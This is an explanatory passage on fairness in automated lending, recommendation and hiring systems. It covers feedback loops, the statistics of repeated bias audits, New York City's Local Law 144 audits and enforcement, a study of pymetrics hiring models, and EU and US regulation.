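In one example, a lender has applicants from two groups. Of every 100 people in group A, 60 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 20 have a 75 percent chance and 20 have a 50 percent chance. In group B, the numbers are 10, 10 and 80. The lender knows these chances and picks the most profitable policy that the rules allow.

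| Rule | Loans per 100 people in A | Loans per 100 people in B | Average change in score, A | Average change in score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness limit | 60 | 10 | +31.5 | +5.3 |
| Equal lending rates, groups of equal size | 20 | 20 | +10.5 | +7.1 |
| Equal lending rates, A four times as large | 60 | 60 | +31.5 | −7.9 |

When the groups are the same size, the lender equalises the rates mostly by refusing good borrowers in group A. Group B gains slightly, but group A loses a lot. When group A is four times as large, those borrowers are too valuable to refuse, so the lender accepts losses on group B instead. It lends to 40 people in every 100 who have only an even chance of repaying. Half of them default, leaving group B with lower scores than if nobody had borrowed.

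Equal opportunity would not prevent this. In the second situation, it requires the lender to approve the same share of each group's future repayers. The cheapest way to do that is to make about 64 loans per 100 people in group B, which lowers the group's average score by 9.5 points.

Liu, Dean and colleagues proved that either kind of limit can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A lender that only seeks profit never lowers the average if it is stricter than the borrowers' own interests require, as it is here. But this lender refuses everyone with a 75 percent chance of repaying, so group B gains less than it could. The group gains most when the lender accepts its top 20 percent. A limit helps the group if it moves the lender towards that point, but harms the group if it pushes the lender far past it.

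The table also assumes that the lender judges people accurately. Liu, Dean and colleagues found that fairness limits do better when the lender underestimates a group, because some of the extra loans then go to people who would have repaid all along. Selective labels and prejudiced records tend to produce such underestimates. The table is therefore a reason to avoid forcing loans on people who are likely to default, but a weak argument against limits that correct an underestimate.

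### What a second round changes

The average score after one round can also mislead, because it can fall even as more of the group's members qualify for a loan on purely commercial terms. This would happen if 75 points were enough to move a borrower up one step, from a 50 to a 75 percent chance of repaying or from 75 to 90 percent. With 60 loans, about 16 in every 100 people in group B would have a 90 percent chance the following year, up from 10, and 20 would have a 75 percent chance, also up from 10. About 23 would have defaulted, and the group's average score would have fallen.

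That result is good only if we think the new opportunities outweigh the 23 defaults. The 20-loan policy seems clearly better, because it gets the same 16 people into the top category with only three or four defaults.

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Is Not Static*, simulated lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention over many rounds. They found that analysing a single step gives an incomplete picture of the long run. As in the lending example, the main weakness is that the researchers chose how people respond to a decision. Real borrowers may give up after a refusal, lose a job or move to another lender.

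### How a gap can return on a social network

*Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2022) tested two common kinds of fairness constraint in the simulation of contact suggestions mentioned earlier, in which men gained a growing advantage. One equalises the groups' exposure in the suggestions, and the other equalises how useful the suggestions are. The results looked fair in aggregate, but neither constraint stopped the bias from growing over the long term.

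For example, suppose a network suggests each man and each woman to other members 100 times a month, so exposure is equal. Members send an invitation after 10 percent of the suggestions of men and 8 percent of the suggestions of women. After one month, the average man has 10 new contacts and the average woman has 8. After two years, they have 240 and 192. The difference has grown from 2 contacts to 48, although the network met its limit every month.

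The problem gets worse if well-connected people attract more invitations, or if the model gives higher scores to people with many contacts. The 48 missing contacts then lower women's predicted scores, and the re-ranker has to move women further up the list each month to keep exposure equal. If the network ended the limit after two years, women would be further behind than before the limit began.

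If the network set its limit on accumulated contacts instead of monthly exposure, it would have to suggest women about 125 times a month for every 100 suggestions of men just to stop the difference in contacts from growing. Many people who accept equal exposure would object to that, so the choice between the two limits is partly moral.

A limit can also improve the data that a system learns from. The VRS wins more auctions for people like Anna, which gives Meta's click model data about users who would otherwise not have seen the advertisement. If the model had underestimated how often they click, ordinary retraining could correct the mistake, and the VRS would need smaller multipliers over time. If they do click less, the gap in predictions would remain. Guidehouse's coverage figures measure delivery after the multiplier is applied, and Imana and colleagues' advertisements ran for only a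 day, so neither can show which of these happened. Meta could show this by publishing the size of its multipliers in 2023 and now.

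## Ongoing audits and what they catch

A fairness constraint that works now can stop working after the model learns from new clicks, or after a different mix of people starts using the service. If a hiring tool retrains every week, a yearly audit tests one version and leaves about 51 others unchecked. Even a model that has stopped learning can begin to disadvantage a group when the applicants or the jobs change. Repeated audits can catch such changes, but auditors who check often will also raise more false alarms.

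### The steps of a repeated audit

Suppose software recommends applicants for interview and learns every week from recruiters' decisions. The auditors first choose an outcome and the groups to compare. They could measure recommendations, which are plentiful and come directly from the software, or hires, which matter more to applicants but are rarer and also depend on the interviewers. The groups should include combinations of race and sex, such as Black women.

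Next, the auditors need to know which group each applicant belongs to. They can ask applicants, though many won't answer, or estimate race from names and postcodes, which tends to make gaps look smaller. They then sample the current version's decisions. If they sampled the whole past year instead, a nine-point gap that opened last month would average out to less than one point.

In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana of Chapman University recommends also advancing a small random sample of applicants whom the tool would have rejected. This exploration would show whether the tool rejects the right people.

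The usual way to compare groups in hiring is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If the tool recommends 30 percent of group A and 21 percent of group B, the ratio for B is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, which is below the customary threshold of 0.80. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and also requires the difference to be statistically significant. The gap between 30 and 21 percent could easily be chance with 100 applicants from each group, but with 200 from each it is just statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

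The ratio of pass rates is a lenient test when a tool accepts most people. If 90 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B pass, the ratio is 0.83, even though the tool rejects people in group B two and a half times as often as people in group A.

When a comparison flags a gap, auditors can run last week's and this week's versions of the system on the same applicants. If both versions produce the gap, the applicants or the jobs have probably changed. If only the new version does, the latest update caused it, and the auditors can look at which clicks, ratings or rejections went into the training data.

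The company might then restore the old version, correct the labels or add a fairness constraint. It should test the repair by running the repaired and unrepaired versions on the same new applicants. Waiting to see if the gap shrinks is misleading. Alarms tend to come in weeks when chance has exaggerated the gap, so it will usually look smaller the following week even if the repair did nothing.

### Opposite gaps that cancel out

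A company that hires for several jobs can pass an audit of its overall figures while failing in every job. In this example, 500 people from each group apply for each of two jobs.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 150 (30%) | 105 (21%) | 0.70, for B |
| Warehouse | 105 (21%) | 150 (30%) | 0.70, for A |
| Both jobs together | 255 (25.5%) | 255 (25.5%) | 1.00 |

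Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the tool selects half of all warehouse applicants and a tenth of all finance applicants, whatever their group. If 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B apply for warehouse work, and the rest apply for finance, the overall selection rates are 42 and 18 percent, a ratio of 0.43.

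Auditors should therefore compare groups within each job. This means running many more tests on smaller samples, which makes false alarms more likely.

### False alarms from weekly checks

A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of finding a gap when there is none. If auditors run one test a week for a year, each on new applicants, and the tool treats both groups alike throughout, the chance of at least one false alarm is

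1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

or 93 percent. On average there will be 2.6 false alarms a year, and staff who have investigated a few of them may take the next alarm less seriously.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5 percent between the 52 tests, so that each has about a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5 percent. However, the stricter test misses more real gaps. With 500 applicants from each group every week, the ordinary test would detect the gap between 30 and 21 percent about 90 percent of the time, and the stricter one about half the time. The auditors must also decide in advance how many tests to run.

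Weekly audits can still raise false alarms when each week's applicants are added to one growing sample. Over 52 checks at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly a third, and it approaches 100 percent if the checks continue indefinitely.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Statisticians have developed tests that keep the risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit however often someone looks at the results. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B at random. After each pair, the stake changes as follows:

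- if the tool recommends only the applicant from A, multiply the stake by 1.2
- if it recommends only the applicant from B, multiply the stake by 0.8
- if it recommends both or neither, leave the stake alone

If the tool treats the groups alike, the first two results are equally likely, so the stake's expected value stays at $1. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the expected value above $1. Jean Ville proved a general version of this result in 1939. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and raise the alarm at $20, with at most a 5 percent risk of ever raising a false alarm.

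If the tool really recommends 30 percent of A and 21 percent of B, the stake will typically reach $20 after about 290 pairs. This bet can detect only bias against B, but the auditor can test for bias against either group by splitting the dollar between two opposite bets.

The method can be slow to detect a bias that appears after a long fair period, which matters for a system that keeps learning. The stake usually shrinks while the tool is fair. At 50 pairs a week, it would typically be worth a tiny fraction of a cent after six months. If a bias then appeared, the alarm would take about another six months to sound, compared with six weeks for a new bet started at that point.

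One solution is to divide the dollar into twelve parts and start a new bet with one part each month. The risk of a false alarm over the year is still at most 5 percent if the auditor counts all the stakes and unspent money together. A new monthly bet would typically detect the bias in about 11 weeks. Betting the whole dollar at the right moment would be faster, but nobody knows that moment in advance.

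### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers may not use certain automated tools without an independent audit from the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The summary gives impact ratios by race, sex and the two combined, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not cover age or disability.

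Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these audits and notices as a job seeker would. Of 391 employers, 18 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted a notice. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies can use the same tool and only one of them need an audit. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

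Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. Fines under the law could reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more. Published audits may therefore show better results than the tools in general use would.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 they found, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result from Wright and colleagues, in which 96 percent of individual ratios exceeded 0.8, because one audit can contain many ratios. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one will.

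Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool recommended 30 percent of group A and 54 of the 200 applicants known to be in group B, so that B's recommendation rate is 0.90 times A's. Suppose also that the group of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 belong to B, the ratio would be 0.72 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.39 if it had recommended them all.

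Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the audits that reported how many applicants were missing. Assuming the worst for each group in turn, they found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

Some audits hardly tested the tool. The law allows invented "test data" when there is too little real data, and one auditor filled the gap with computer-generated random scores. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit containing few or none of its own decisions.

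The audits also don't show whether the tools improved. Gerchick and colleagues found that only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and others mixed old and new data. Many did not identify the tool's version, so a change in the ratio could reflect a new model, new applicants or a different choice of data.

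### The comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

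Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better checks of audits. It refused to investigate all the possible violations, find out why there were so few complaints, or set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

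DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, more money and a data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the agency issued its first fines under the law in 2026. Mills names no employer, so the claim about fines needs confirmation. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

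### A hiring tool with no gap on average

Bommasani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, studied real decisions by pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for many employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants whose play resembled that of the staff. On average, the models recommended 58 percent of applicants for a position, and employers typically rejected the others.

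The data covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers calculated impact ratios for all positions together and then for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. In the table, a position has a gap only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

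| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Overall impact ratio | Positions with a gap | Positions with a gap, after correcting for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The overall ratios match the reassuring results that pymetrics had published. But 26 percent of applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants went to positions that still showed a gap after the correction. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group in each position, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

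The correction deals with the problem of repeated testing. The analysis of Black applicants covered 772 positions, and 772 tests at the 5 percent level would produce about 39 significant results even if no position had a gap. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which starts by ranking the tests by p-value, the chance of seeing so large a difference if there were no real gap. It then finds the last place, k, where

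p-value ≤ 0.05 × k ÷ number of tests

and flags every test up to that place. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tests to 5 percent, provided the tests are suitably independent. It is less strict than dividing the 5 percent between all the tests, and so finds more real gaps.

About 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues think this made them miss some gaps, partly because it left many positions with too few applicants of known race to analyse. They also could not measure how well anyone would have done the job, so the gaps they found do not prove that any employer acted illegally.

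The gaps are surprising because pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before release. Outside researchers found in an earlier study, funded by pymetrics, that seven models had a limit on the impact ratio during training. One possible explanation for the gaps is that later job applicants differed from the people in the company's training data. A limit that holds in training may then fail in use, which is a strong reason to keep auditing after launch.

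These models learned from employers' existing staff, and the study does not follow them through repeated updates. It is therefore evidence of what a pooled audit can miss, not of bias learned from live behaviour.

Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that no single employer's audit could reveal. Ten percent of people who applied for four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4 percent of those who applied for ten. These rates are higher than would be expected if the decisions for each position were independent. An employer sees only its own rejections, so it can't tell when the same software has also rejected an applicant elsewhere.

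### What different auditors can see

Bommasani and colleagues could test each position because pymetrics gave them data on individual decisions and had no right to veto their findings, but most outsiders get much less access.

| Auditor | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Every model version, the training data and the full record of decisions | Independence, and often applicants' race |
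| A hired auditor | The data or totals that the client supplies | Direct access to the model and its training data |
| An outsider without the company's help | Results from its own test profiles or advertisements | Real applicants' outcomes and the model's history |
| Researchers with a data agreement | Individual decisions and scores | Any guarantee that access will continue |

Internal staff are in the best position to catch a bias as it develops, because they can compare successive versions of a system on the same people, but they are also the easiest to ignore. A hired auditor is somewhat more independent, but the client still pays and often chooses the data. For example, the consultants who check Meta's advertising system use Meta's totals. Outsiders can test a platform without its permission by running paired advertisements, but this doesn't let them trace a gap to a particular update.

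Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

### Do audits reduce bias?

There is little evidence that an audit has led to a measured fall in bias, and the best example comes from face analysis, not hiring. A public audit named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found that their software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the software in 2019, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

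Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for this group. The contrast suggests that public criticism helped, although the audited companies were not a random sample. They could also have tuned their software to the audit's known set of photographs. They had released new versions of a product, so the result provides little evidence about systems that learn continuously from users.

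Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot know whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Meta's repeated reviews show smaller gaps in housing advertisements over time, but a legal settlement required the improvement. A convincing test would randomly assign some companies or products to frequent audits and use the same method to measure the gaps in all of them before and after.

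### Europe's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market or into service. Developers must build these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

The Act classes many employment systems as high-risk, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The duties for these systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, so no employer or developer has yet had to show that a hiring system meets Article 15(4).

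The article sets no maximum gap and no schedule for audits. Other parts of the Act require developers to monitor high-risk systems after launch, but developers of hiring systems can generally carry out the required pre-launch assessment themselves. They also don't need a new assessment for later changes that they planned and documented in the original one. This makes sense for a system that updates every day, but it means protection against a developing bias will depend heavily on how well the developer monitors the system.

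### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

Impact ratios matter in American law because of disparate impact, the theory behind the Workday case. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop it from their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

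On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and advised the EEOC that its disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent. According to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ called the EEOC’s disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional*, the opinion would require plaintiffs in disparate impact cases to show strong evidence of causation and identify an equally effective alternative, and would make it easier for employers to defend a practice as necessary for the business.

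The opinion does not bind courts. It also does not change Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Mills reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September declaring disparate-impact liability lawful and enforceable.

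The federal government now treats attention to racial outcomes with suspicion, but an employer that stops auditing could still lose a private lawsuit over a gap it failed to notice. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. Auditors could still calculate impact ratios without them, but companies would have less reason to use 0.80 as the threshold for investigating.

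On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted to end a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of companies to report the make-up of their workforces (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026). New York City's Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from those reports, so the city may now have to define its own. The reports could not have replaced an audit of a hiring tool, because they covered employees but not rejected applicants.
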